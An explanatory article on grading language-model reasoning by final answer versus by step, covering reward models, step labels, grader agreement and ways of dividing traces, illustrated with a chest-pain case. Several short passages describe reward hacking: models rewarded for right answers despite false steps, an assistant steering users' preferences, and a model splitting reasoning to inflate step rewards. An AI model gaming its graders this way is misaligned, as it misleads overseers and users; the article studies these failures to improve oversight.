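# Grading reasoning step by step in law, medicine and research

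## Grading the answer and grading the steps

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, usually writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. Researchers can grade the response in two ways. Outcome grading gives the whole response one grade based on the final answer. Step grading splits the trace into steps and grades each one. The grader may be a person or another model, and needs a reference standard to check the work against, such as an answer key, a clinical guideline or a court's judgment.

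A grade-school problem shows the difference. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print a question about a man who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and who goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? One model's solution went roughly like this:

1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
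2. There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.
3. Final answer: 12.

The final answer, 12, is correct, so an outcome grader passes the solution. A step grader passes line 1 but fails line 2, because there are not two days in a day. The team picked this solution as a bad case, and it came from a model rewarded in training only for correct final answers.

Right answers that contain a wrong step are much more common on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of human-labelled maths solutions written by 2024 models, 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school word problems contain an error, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of its four problem sets. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models graded a newer model's solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American high-school maths competition. The panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per right-answer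 solution and rated 0.17 per solution as fatal. For wrong-answer solutions, the averages were 4.86 defects and 2.31 fatal ones.

A false step does not always break an argument. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a false step in 24 of 154 physics solutions with right answers. Its grading rules counted any false claim as an error, even one in an approach the model tried and dropped, however little the claim mattered to the final answer.

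In medicine, too, models can give correct answers with unsound reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on multiple-choice questions from the Spanish residency exam and asked for a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of the correct answers included a clinically unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. A fifth model graded the reasons using doctors' published commentaries. It also failed reasons that were just too vague, so some of these failures are probably poor explanations rather than medical errors.

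### Reward models and their uses

People cannot read every trace, so developers train models to do the grading. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels and gives a whole response one score. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a problem p has a solution with steps τ₁ to τₙ, and the two kinds of model compute

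ORM: r = R(p, τ₁, …, τₙ)

PRM: rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ)

The PRM thus scores step i given the steps before it. In the simplest form of training, every label y is 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), every score r lies between 0 and 1, and the penalty for a score is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]. If the label is 1, the penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. A PRM's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each step. For the face-mask solution, an ORM would learn from the single label 1. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, so under their scheme a PRM would learn from the labels 1, 0, 0.

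These scores can be used for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses to the same problem and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With a PRM, the step scores first have to be combined into one number, for instance by taking the lowest. The method can find a right answer only if at least one of the N responses has it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight responses per problem on seven benchmarks. On average, the most common answer was right 66.2% of the time and at least one of the eight was right 74.7% of the time, so even a perfect grader could have added only 8.5 points over taking the most common answer.

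The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. The model writes responses, the grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, GRPO, which compares responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the results are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update then pushes the model toward the first two responses and away from the others. With outcome rewards, every word of a response gets the same push, so training on the face-mask solution would reinforce the sentence about two days in a day along with the correct arithmetic.

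Rewarding each step lets training treat different parts of an answer differently. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a small model, Mistral-7B, a reward at the end of each step. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% with outcome rewards.

AI safety researchers care whether training grades answers or steps because grading outcomes rewards whatever produces a good-looking outcome. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which might steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead grades each action on its merits, the assistant gains no reward from a later shift in the user's preferences. A right answer can hide unsafe reasoning as well as bad arithmetic. Yeadon and colleagues compare traces that reach a right answer through faulty reasoning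 to reward hacking, where a system scores well by means its designers did not want. Some outcomes also come too late to grade. The research organisation Ought (2022) argued in *Supervise process, not outcomes* that outcome data for work such as multi-decade forecasting or policy are expensive or impossible to collect. These are arguments rather than experimental results. They also have a known weakness, because a grader sees only what the model wrote, and Uesato and colleagues caution that this need not match the computation inside the model.

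### Where step labels come from

A PRM needs a label for every step in its training data. Developers get these labels from human annotators, a model acting as grader, or sampled continuations.

Step labels first came from human annotators. The best-known early collection is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It holds about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems, and annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their annotations because the annotators agreed too little with others or had flagged the problem as ambiguous. Annotation is also slow, and harder problems need more expert annotators. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set of solutions to very difficult maths problems, the labelling took over 500 hours, with three rounds of review after the initial pass.

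Using a model as the grader is much cheaper. The developer writes down the criteria, and a capable model applies them to each step. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects besides maths, sorts steps into GOOD, OK and BAD. A GOOD step has to be correct, fit what came before, move in a reasonable direction, and be easy to verify. A step that takes detailed calculation or an obscure reference to verify counts as BAD, even if it is true. This rule may do little harm in school algebra, but in law it would fail sound steps that rest on old and little-known cases.

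Sampled continuations need no judgement of the step at all. Wang and colleagues cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it several times from there, and count how many of the finished solutions reach the known answer:

score of the step = (continuations that reach the known answer) ÷ (all continuations)

If 6 of 8 continuations reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. A "hard" version gives the step a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise, so this step would get a 1. Nobody has to read the solutions, but a computer has to generate 80 continuations to grade a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step.

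Zhang and colleagues point out that this number estimates the chance of later success, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge whether the step is correct now. If the model continues the face-mask solution after line 2, it will answer 12 nearly every time, so the false line scores close to 1. A sound step in a hard problem can score 0 because the model is too weak to finish the solution.

The method also requires a known, correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. On such questions, grading steps by sampled continuations would reward steps that lead to the flawed official answer.

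Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested how well each located the first error in a solution. The test is scored from 0 to 100 and combines performance on solutions with and without errors. The PRM trained on human labels did clearly best, scoring 56.5, compared with 46.5 for the one trained on a model grader's labels and 40.1 for the one trained on labels from sampled continuations. The human set was less than a third the size of either of the other two. The order reversed when the team used the same PRMs for best-of-8 selection, but the scores there differed by only about a point from highest to lowest, and that test checks only final answers.

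Combining labeling methods helps. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the model grader and the continuations agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data remained, and the resulting PRM did about as well as one trained on all of the model grader's labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system, MedS³, whose developers started with around 8,000 human-curated examples and expanded them automatically.

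### Measuring agreement between graders

To find out whether step labels mean anything, researchers usually have two graders label the same steps and see how often they match. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two graders each call 90% of steps correct, at random. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

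If these graders agree on 90% of steps, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of graders and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

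Yeadon and colleagues compared the error locations that physicists chose with those from a separate review by AI models. When both sides named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% for picking steps at random. Putting those figures into the kappa formula gives roughly 0.43. (Kappa proper would work out chance from how often each side chose each label.)

Agreement can also vary widely within a single dataset. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps taken by models that search for documents and then answer a question. When a frontier model audited those labels, kappa was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the grader had to decide whether a passage of thinking added anything new and useful. The 0.12 is a rough figure because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

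### Why mathematics was the easy case

Most of this work began in mathematics, partly because mathematicians agree on the rules of inference, so a step either follows or it doesn't. A program can sometimes check this. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) rewrote each step of a logic solution as a self-contained inference and used Z3, an automated logic checker, to test whether it was valid. A maths problem also normally contains all the information needed to solve it, and often has a single right answer, which outcome labels and sampled continuations depend on. Uesato and colleagues also expect correct answers and correct steps to go together more often in maths than elsewhere, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

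In law, medicine and research, the final answer often can't show whether the steps were sound. A doctor who suspects a heart attack before the blood tests are back may reason well and still be wrong, because the information was incomplete. Two lawyers can argue from the same precedent to opposite conclusions, and the court's choice of one does not show that the loser's steps were invalid. Several study designs may be good ways to answer a research question, and the result that would settle which was best may take years or never come.

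Even in physics, a model can be marked wrong for something unrelated to its reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because the answer depended on the maximum number of load cycles assumed. The answer key used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it was marked wrong.

Grading a step by whether sampled continuations reach the right answer requires a known answer, and using a checker like Z3 requires agreed rules. Without these, people and models have to judge against written criteria, often rubric items, which are points fixed before grading that the grader looks for in the response. Liu and colleagues warn that if the rubric misses an important requirement, the grade can mislead even when the feedback reads well. Someone also has to decide where a step in a diagnosis or a legal argument begins and ends before anyone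 can grade it.

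## What counts as a step without formal rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into the problem of defining a step when it tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mostly with outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper about the model, lists PRMs among the methods that failed. It says that a fine-grained step is hard to define explicitly in general reasoning, that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and that using a model to grade steps inevitably leads to reward hacking. The paper bases the point about defining steps on experience and gives no measurements for it. It also cautions that the failures do not prove PRMs unworkable. In DeepSeek's experiments, a PRM was good at re-ranking finished responses, but in large-scale training its benefits were small for the computation it took.

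An invented case from emergency medicine shows what makes the definition hard. A 58-year-old man arrives with chest pain, and a model writes this advice for the doctor:

1. The patient has high blood pressure and has had severe chest pain for an hour.
2. His ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows changes that fit a poor blood supply to the heart.
3. His blood contains raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.
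4. A heart attack is the most likely diagnosis, and he needs treatment urgently.
5. Treatment for a heart attack usually includes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood slower to clot.
6. Give heparin, an anticoagulant, now.

The patient needs urgent treatment, so an outcome grader with that answer key passes the response. The doctor gives the heparin. The model's reasoning leaves out aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery, and the doctor hasn't considered it either. A dissection can cause the same pain and ECG changes, and an anticoagulant such as heparin can make the bleeding worse.

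Doctors do mistake aortic dissection for a heart attack. Asouhidou and Asteri (2009), in *Acute aortic dissection*, reviewed 49 patients with dissection at a Greek hospital and found that 15 were first misdiagnosed, 12 of them with a heart attack. A case report, *A Type A Aortic Dissection Mimicking an Acute Myocardial Infarction*, describes a 54-year-old man with ECG changes like those in line 2 and warns that heparin and other standard heart-attack treatments may be catastrophic for such patients. Dissection is rare, however, with about 2,000 cases a year in the United States according to the case report. The Greek study covered only patients who had a dissection, so a doctor cannot use its figures to estimate how likely dissection is in a new patient with chest pain.

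### Five candidate units

A grader could divide this case in at least five ways.

| Unit | What fixes its boundaries | What the grader checks it against | Example from the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch of text | Line breaks, sentence ends or a set length | The patient's records and medical references | Line 3 |
| Inference | A conclusion and the premises offered for it | The field's accepted rules about what supports what | From lines 2 and 3 to the diagnosis in line 4 |
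| Sub-question | A question that someone must settle before reaching the answer | An expert's answer to that question | Could an anticoagulant harm this patient? |
| Duty | A hypothesis and the checks it calls for | A guideline or an expert's list of checks | Consider dissection before giving an anticoagulant |
| Action | The moment someone does something | What a competent doctor would do with the same information | Giving heparin |

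Steps that are just stretches of text are the easiest to produce, because a program can split the text at every line break. Zheng and colleagues describe one automatic method that works at several levels, from single tokens (words or parts of words) to full responses, and another that sets the size of the steps by how confident the model is.

The line divisions may not match the steps in the reasoning, though. Line 4 contains both a diagnosis and a judgement of urgency, and either could be right without the other. Line 6 is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), pointed out that the same sentence can convey information in one situation and justify a step in an argument in another. Line 5 is true as a report of what doctors usually do, but unsafe as a rule for treating this patient. A grader who checks only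 whether each line is true will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in how line 5 is used.

Toulmin also gave a well-known account of the parts of an inference. Suppose someone claims that Harry is a British subject. If a listener asks, "What have you got to go on?", the answer, that Harry was born in Bermuda, is the data. If the listener then asks, "How do you get there?", the answer is the warrant, a general rule that licenses the move from data to claim. Here the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are normally British. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out the other three elements. The backing is the reason to accept the warrant, in this case nationality law. The qualifier, "presumably", gives the strength of the conclusion. A rebuttal is an exception that would defeat the conclusion, for instance that Harry has since become an American.

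The inference that leads to heparin looks like this in Toulmin's terms:

- **Data:** the patient is probably having a heart attack.
- **Warrant:** doctors may give an anticoagulant to someone having a heart attack.
- **Backing:** clinical trials and guidelines.
- **Qualifier:** normally.
- **Claim:** this patient should get heparin.
- **Rebuttal:** unless he has a condition, such as a dissection, that makes an anticoagulant dangerous.

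The model's advice includes the data, the claim and, in line 5, something close to the warrant, but no rebuttal. A grader will pass the inference if they check only whether the conclusion normally follows, but fail it if they also check whether the response dealt with the known exceptions.

The standard for a warrant depends on the field. Verheij repeats three of Toulmin's examples. The rule that a whale will be a mammal rests on a system of classification, the rule that a Bermudan will be a Briton rests on statutes, and the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim rests on statistics. The three rules have the same form, but a grader would have to check each against a different kind of source.

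Inferences are also hard to grade because, as Toulmin observed, people state their data but leave their warrants implicit. *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant* argues that it is a mistake to pick out any statement in a text as its warrant. If so, the grader has to supply the rule, and two graders may supply different ones. For example, the move to line 4 passes under the rule "patients with these findings usually have a heart attack" but fails if "usually" is replaced with "always".

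If a step is defined by a sub-question, it covers whatever settles that question, however many sentences that takes. Similarly, Toulmin says that if a listener disputes the data, the speaker has to settle that point with a preliminary argument before returning to the main one. Lawyers can also lay out a dispute this way, as a tree of issues. In the chest-pain case, the result depends on who writes the questions. If the grader takes them from the response, they will be whether this is a heart attack, whether it is urgent and which drug to give, all of which the response answers. If a cardiologist writes them beforehand, they will probably include whether an anticoagulant could harm this patient, which the response does not answer.

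A grader who checks only the answers to sub-questions can miss bad reasoning, because this is outcome grading on a smaller scale. If the model had called heparin safe because the patient was under 60, and the patient had turned out not to have a dissection, the answer would have passed.

The idea of a duty comes from accounts of how doctors test hypotheses. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes studies from the 1970s in which doctors and students thought aloud while seeing standardised patients, people trained to present a particular case. The doctors formed one or a few hypotheses early, then gathered information to confirm or refute them. *Transforming clinical reasoning* describes this as a cycle of proposing a diagnosis, ordering or interpreting a test, refining the diagnosis and starting again. Once someone has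 proposed a diagnosis, certain checks are due, and a grader can mark each one as satisfied, unresolved or violated, the labels used in *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026). For a suspected heart attack, a careful doctor would consider dissection before giving an anticoagulant. The response doesn't mention dissection, so that duty is still unresolved when the heparin is given.

The checks have to be specific to the disease. Schmidt and Mamede report that medical students test hypotheses the same way experts do, and that the experts did better because their hypotheses were better. A grader who only looked for hypothesis testing would therefore learn little about the quality of a diagnosis.

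Duties also depend on someone proposing the right hypothesis. If the model had diagnosed indigestion, the duties attached to a heart attack would not have applied, and the grader would have had to rely on the indigestion list to include heart disease. Someone must also decide how much checking satisfies a duty. Scanning every patient with a suspected heart attack would delay treatment for many people to find a rare condition, while writing "dissection unlikely" takes almost no effort.

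An action is the easiest unit to locate in time. A grader can ask whether a competent doctor, knowing what this doctor knew, would have given heparin at that moment. A grader who reads that standard as usual practice will pass the action, because heparin is part of the usual treatment for a heart attack, but one who asks what should have happened first will see that the doctor hadn't considered dissection. Grading actions also shows when this omission became dangerous, since there was still time to consider dissection until the doctor gave the drug. But a grader can learn little from an action about the reasons behind it, and has no event to grade when the doctor fails to act.

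### Dividing the response or dividing the standard

Graders can find the missing dissection check with several of these units, provided that they bring a list of what should have been there. This is the difference between two procedures that people often confuse because both produce a set of small grades. A grader can divide the response and grade each piece, or divide the standard into rubric items and look for each one in the response. The two scores have different denominators:

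share of pieces that pass = pieces that pass ÷ pieces in the response

coverage = required points the response addresses ÷ required points

Suppose a grader checks the six lines of advice one by one and accepts line 6 as standard treatment. The response scores 6 out of 6. The same response scores 4 out of 5 if the grader instead uses a cardiologist's rubric with five items: mention the ECG changes, mention the troponin, suspect a heart attack, call for urgent treatment, and consider dissection before giving an anticoagulant.

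Neither procedure can replace the other. If the model adds the false line "Heparin will dissolve the clot" (heparin only keeps clots from forming or growing), the first score falls to 6 out of 7, or 86%. The second stays at 4 out of 5 because no rubric item concerns how heparin works. If the model then adds ten true but useless lines, the first score rises to 16 out of 17, or 94%, even though the answer still contains the false line and omits dissection.

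Coverage counts a point as addressed even if the response gets it wrong. For example, the model could write that dissection is impossible because the patient has no back pain. This is bad reasoning, since some patients with a dissection have no back pain, but coverage would still rise to 5 out of 5. The grader therefore has to judge the relevant passage as well as find it, which again requires deciding what makes a piece of reasoning correct.

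The choice also affects how a developer can use the grades. Training can lower the reward at a false line. When the response omits a rubric item, no line contains the error, so the developer can either lower the reward for the whole response or assign the fault to line 6, where the model recommended the drug without the check.

### Omissions

Every response leaves out countless things, so an omission counts as an error only against some view of what was relevant. The chest-pain advice also leaves out the patient's shoe size, which isn't an error because shoe size is irrelevant. Writing down everything that is relevant may be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* makes this point about scientific laws that allow exceptions, which nobody can list in full because people have not yet met some of them and may be unable to imagine them. A list of required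 checks in medicine has the same limit, and a grader can use one to catch a failure to consider dissection because doctors already know about that condition.

Omissions also differ in kind. Toulmin, as Verheij quotes him, distinguishes Harry's birth in Bermuda from the fact that his parents were not aliens. The birth by itself creates a presumption that Harry is British. The fact about his parents removes one possible exception and so tends to confirm the presumption. If the chest-pain response had left out the ECG and the troponin, its diagnosis would have had very little support. Leaving out dissection still leaves the diagnosis with support, but untested against a dangerous exception. In this case the missing exception should not get a smaller penalty than missing data would, because the harm from giving heparin to someone with a dissection is so great. A grader therefore needs to know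 how much harm an omission could cause as well as how it affects the argument.

Omissions are also hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a flight database, where a flight that isn't listed does not exist. Readers can rely on this because everyone knows the convention, but reasoning traces have no such convention. A doctor who writes nothing about dissection may have done the common check of comparing blood pressure in both arms and found no difference, or may never have considered dissection. Cao and Chen treat unobserved information as missing rather than negative. That is the safer reading in an emergency department, although it will mean failing some doctors and models for poor note-keeping.

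### Conclusions that new facts overturn

In a mathematical proof, a false conclusion means that a premise or a step is wrong. Most reasoning outside mathematics is defeasible, which means that true premises can support a conclusion well even though it turns out to be false. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, uses the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. This person then sees a black swan in Australia and has to give up the conclusion, although the earlier observations were correct. A grader who looks for the first faulty step in this reasoning will not find one.

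Pollock uses the term "defeater" for information that forces someone to withdraw a conclusion, and he distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, like the black swan. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then warns that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still be right, but his report is no longer a good reason to think so.

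In the chest-pain case, a laboratory report that the blood samples were mixed up would undercut the inference from troponin to a heart attack, though the patient may still be having one. A scan showing a torn aorta and healthy arteries to the heart would rebut the diagnosis. Either way, the model was not wrong to treat the findings as evidence of a heart attack when it wrote line 4.

The published case *Aortic Dissection With Pseudoaneurysm Formation Masquerading as Pulmonary Embolism* shows how this can unfold over several days. Doctors gave a patient heparin for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, and a possible heart attack. The chest pain went away, and they put the remaining breathlessness down to the suspected embolism and to fluid around the lungs. Then the patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, began to fall with no clear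 sign of bleeding, and the doctors suspected another diagnosis. A new scan showed that the aorta had widened. A fair grader would ask what the doctors knew at each stage and whether they had checked the alternatives, because a grader who judged by the outcome might fail every early step.

A step can be justified when the model takes it but no longer hold at the end, so a single grade cannot cover both whether it was justified and whether it still holds. The score from a process reward model (PRM) covers only the first, since it does not change when a later step brings a new test result. To cover the second, a grader would have to return to earlier steps and mark which still hold.

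Defeasible reasoning also makes it risky to fail every step after the first mistake, as Uesato and colleagues did with their maths solutions. Pollock counts a conclusion as undefeated if at least one undefeated argument supports it. The mixed-up blood sample removes one reason for diagnosing a heart attack, but the ECG may be enough to support the diagnosis. Pollock adds that the order of sentences in an argument is often an artefact of writing it down. Lines 2 and 3 of the advice could change places without affecting the reasoning, so the position of a mistake in the text is a poor guide to what depends on it. Pollock instead uses a graph that links each conclusion to its reasons and to anything that defeats them. A grader with such a graph could see which conclusions a mistake affects, but someone would have to draw it first, and traces rarely state all the links.

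### Considerations weighed together

Some decisions depend on several considerations that a grader cannot always judge separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, the pleasure an action would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but becomes a reason not to if the person takes pleasure in the suffering of others. Other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason.

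In most patients with chest pain, for example, the ECG changes in line 2 are a reason to treat for a heart attack, and so to give heparin. In a patient with a dissection, they may mean that the tear has reached the arteries that supply the heart, which makes the case more dangerous and heparin a worse idea. A grader who judges "the ECG changes favour heparin" on its own will be wrong about some patients, whether they mark it correct or incorrect.

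Reasons can also cancel each other out. Pollock imagines people in a windowless room. Jones, whom they trust, comes in and says it is raining. Then Smith, whom they trust equally, comes in and says it is not. Each report is a good reason for its conclusion, but Pollock holds that they should believe neither. A grader who marked the two inferences separately might pass both, even though the only correct move is to draw no conclusion until they have more evidence.

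Philosophers disagree about whether general rules can capture this kind of weighing. Dancy denies that rules guide practical reasoning at all. John Horty has replied that, to the extent they do, the reasoning must be defeasible, and defeasible logic can keep general rules while allowing for exceptions. If Horty is right, experts can write a rubric that states how each consideration normally counts and lists the exceptions they know about. If Dancy is right, a rubric written before the case will sometimes count a consideration in favour of a decision when it should count against it, or the reverse, and the grader must be free to depart from the rubric. In either case, it is often safest to grade the whole act of weighing as one unit, by checking which considerations the response took into account and whether the decision was reasonable given all of them. This unit is larger than most step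 graders use, and the grader again has to give one overall judgement within it.

### Judgments without conscious steps

Experts sometimes reach a conclusion without steps they could write down. Schmidt and Mamede report that radiologists could detect abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after 200 milliseconds. In *The decision-making processes of UK general practice nurse prescribers*, a nurse immediately named shingles when thinking aloud about a patient with pain and spots on the right side of his chest.

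Expertise also shortens the reasoning that people do put into words. Schmidt and Mamede describe a study in which students and experts reasoned about a patient with an infected heart valve and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The students went through the whole chain of events, from contaminated syringes to the symptoms. The experts replaced much of that chain with the single concept of sepsis. They still had the detailed knowledge, and indirect tests suggest that they used it without being aware they were doing so. A grader who gave credit for every intermediate link would score the students above the experts.

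A trace with a gap is hard to grade because the writer may have recognised a familiar pattern or may have guessed. One way to tell is to ignore the missing steps and look at how often this person or model has been right about similar cases. That takes a lot of cases. Schmidt and Mamede report that how well someone diagnosed one case did not predict how well they would diagnose another, even within the same specialty. A good record on heart attacks would not show that a model can recognise a dissection.

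Another way is to grade what happens after the first idea. Many researchers think diagnosis combines fast recognition, which produces a hypothesis, with slower deliberate reasoning, which checks it. The nurse prescribers used their first impression as a starting point and then made themselves consider other diagnoses. A grader may not be able to say whether "shingles" was a good step, but can say whether the nurse considered the alternatives. A cardiologist who recognises a heart attack at a glance still has to consider dissection before giving heparin, and a grader can check for that without knowing where the first idea came from.

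## How reasoning is divided and how large the pieces are

To grade a trace step by step, a developer first has to divide it into steps. Four common methods are splitting at line breaks or full stops, instructing the model to mark its own steps, having a second model divide the finished text by meaning, and placing boundaries where the model's prediction of the next word was least certain.

### Four dividing methods

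A program that splits reasoning at line breaks or full stops needs only the finished text and always divides the same text the same way. But the pieces depend on the layout, so a model that puts every calculation on its own line gets many more grades than one that writes the same reasoning as a paragraph. Full stops are also unreliable in law and medicine because they appear in case names ("Smith v. Jones") and doses ("2.5 mg"). *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that splitting at blank lines breaks up connected thoughts and adds a lot of labelling in long traces.

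The developer can instead prompt the model to wrap each step in tags that a program can read. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, ask for numbered tags around each coherent piece of reasoning. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, also specify what a step must contain. In their puzzles, the model has to find the price of a particular restaurant dish from facts such as how much more one dish costs than another. In each step, it must work out the price of one new dish and state the dish's name and price, so a program can compare that price with the known one.

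A definition this exact is possible because every puzzle is a chain of prices. An instruction for a diagnosis or a legal argument would have to be vaguer, and the model could put five claims inside one pair of tags. Small models also have trouble following required formats. The smallest one Liu and colleagues tested formatted its output wrongly so often that it scored below chance on yes-or-no logic questions. If training adds up the rewards for good steps, a model can also increase its total reward by cutting the same reasoning into more pieces.

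Yang and colleagues take a finished trace, replace every line break with a space, and have a second language model divide the text again. This model should keep related sentences together and make each piece a distinct unit of reasoning, without producing too many pieces or very long ones. They did this for about 2,000 traces, then trained another model on the results so that it would write its solutions with these divisions already in place. In their data, the average solution has 6.9 steps on grade-school problems and 25.8 on AIME problems, or roughly 340 and 500 tokens per step. The method requires an extra model call for each trace it divides. It can also put a mistake and a correct calculation in the same piece, and there is no answer key for boundaries to check the second model's choices against.

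The last method uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. If several tokens are about equally likely, the entropy is high:

H = −Σ p log p

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a response where the model was most uncertain about which token to write. It measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. The paper puts a boundary at each of the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, on the assumption that the reasoning could have gone in different directions there. The team found that large changes in the predicted chance of success were more common at these points. But a model can also be unsure whether to write "so" or "therefore", which makes no difference to the argument. The method also needs the model's probabilities,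 which a developer can't recover from the text alone.

Gao and colleagues place boundaries at 30% of the tokens, so the pieces average just over three tokens each. A doctor could not say whether three tokens of a diagnosis are correct, but Gao and colleagues never grade the pieces. They reward only the final answer and use the boundaries to spread that reward over the response.

### How much the method matters

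Gao and colleagues trained the same image-and-text model with four different rules for dividing reasoning. The scores are percentages, and the last column averages four tests on science and general knowledge.

| Where the pieces end | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 41.6 | 46.1 | 42.1 | 71.3 |
| Numbered steps requested in the prompt | 41.6 | 48.1 | 42.8 | 71.8 |
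| After a fixed number of low-probability tokens | 44.4 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 71.3 |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 52.8 | 47.3 | 45.8 | 72.4 |

The entropy rule scores far higher on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, but the model had trained on problems from the same collection. On the broader tests the rule leads by only 0.6 points, and on LogicVista the numbered steps score higher. All of these scores measure whether final answers are correct, so they give little evidence about which rule produces pieces that a grader can judge accurately.

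Yang and colleagues compared two rules for dividing solutions into steps, using a PRM that scores steps. For each of 30 AIME problems, the PRM had to pick the best of ten solutions, at most two of which were right. It succeeded on 16 problems (53.3%) when a program cut the solutions at words such as "reconsider" and merged the short pieces, and on 15 (50.0%) when the program cut at blank lines. Three other PRMs scored between 27% and 37% under either rule, so the choice of PRM mattered much more than the choice of rule.

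### Small pieces and large pieces

Smaller pieces show more precisely where an error is, but they give the grader less context. A sentence such as "this rules it out" can't be judged without the text around it. A PRM also has to score each piece without the text that follows, which may correct it.

Labelling also takes more work when the reasoning is divided into more pieces. Human annotators read the same text however the developer divides it, so their work grows more slowly than the number of pieces. With sampled continuations, the computation grows in direct proportion to the number of pieces. Yang and colleagues generated eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps, which took about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or more than 80 seconds per step.

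Large pieces are cheaper and easier to understand, but a single grade then has to cover several claims. Suppose a model writes this paragraph about the patient with chest pain:

1. The ECG changes fit a heart attack.
2. They also rule out an aortic dissection.
3. That is wrong, because a dissection can cause the same changes.
4. Dissection is still possible, so check for it before giving heparin.

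Sentence 2 is false and the other three are sound. The scores depend on how the grader divides the paragraph:

| Division | Grades | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sentences | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two halves, cut after sentence 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One paragraph, graded on its final position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One paragraph, graded on every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A doctor who follows this advice will check for a dissection, so the grade in the third row is probably the most useful for deciding whether to act on the advice. A developer who wants to know how often the model makes false claims about dissection needs the sentence grades. The grade in the fourth row is the least informative, because a paragraph that stopped after sentence 2 would get the same one.

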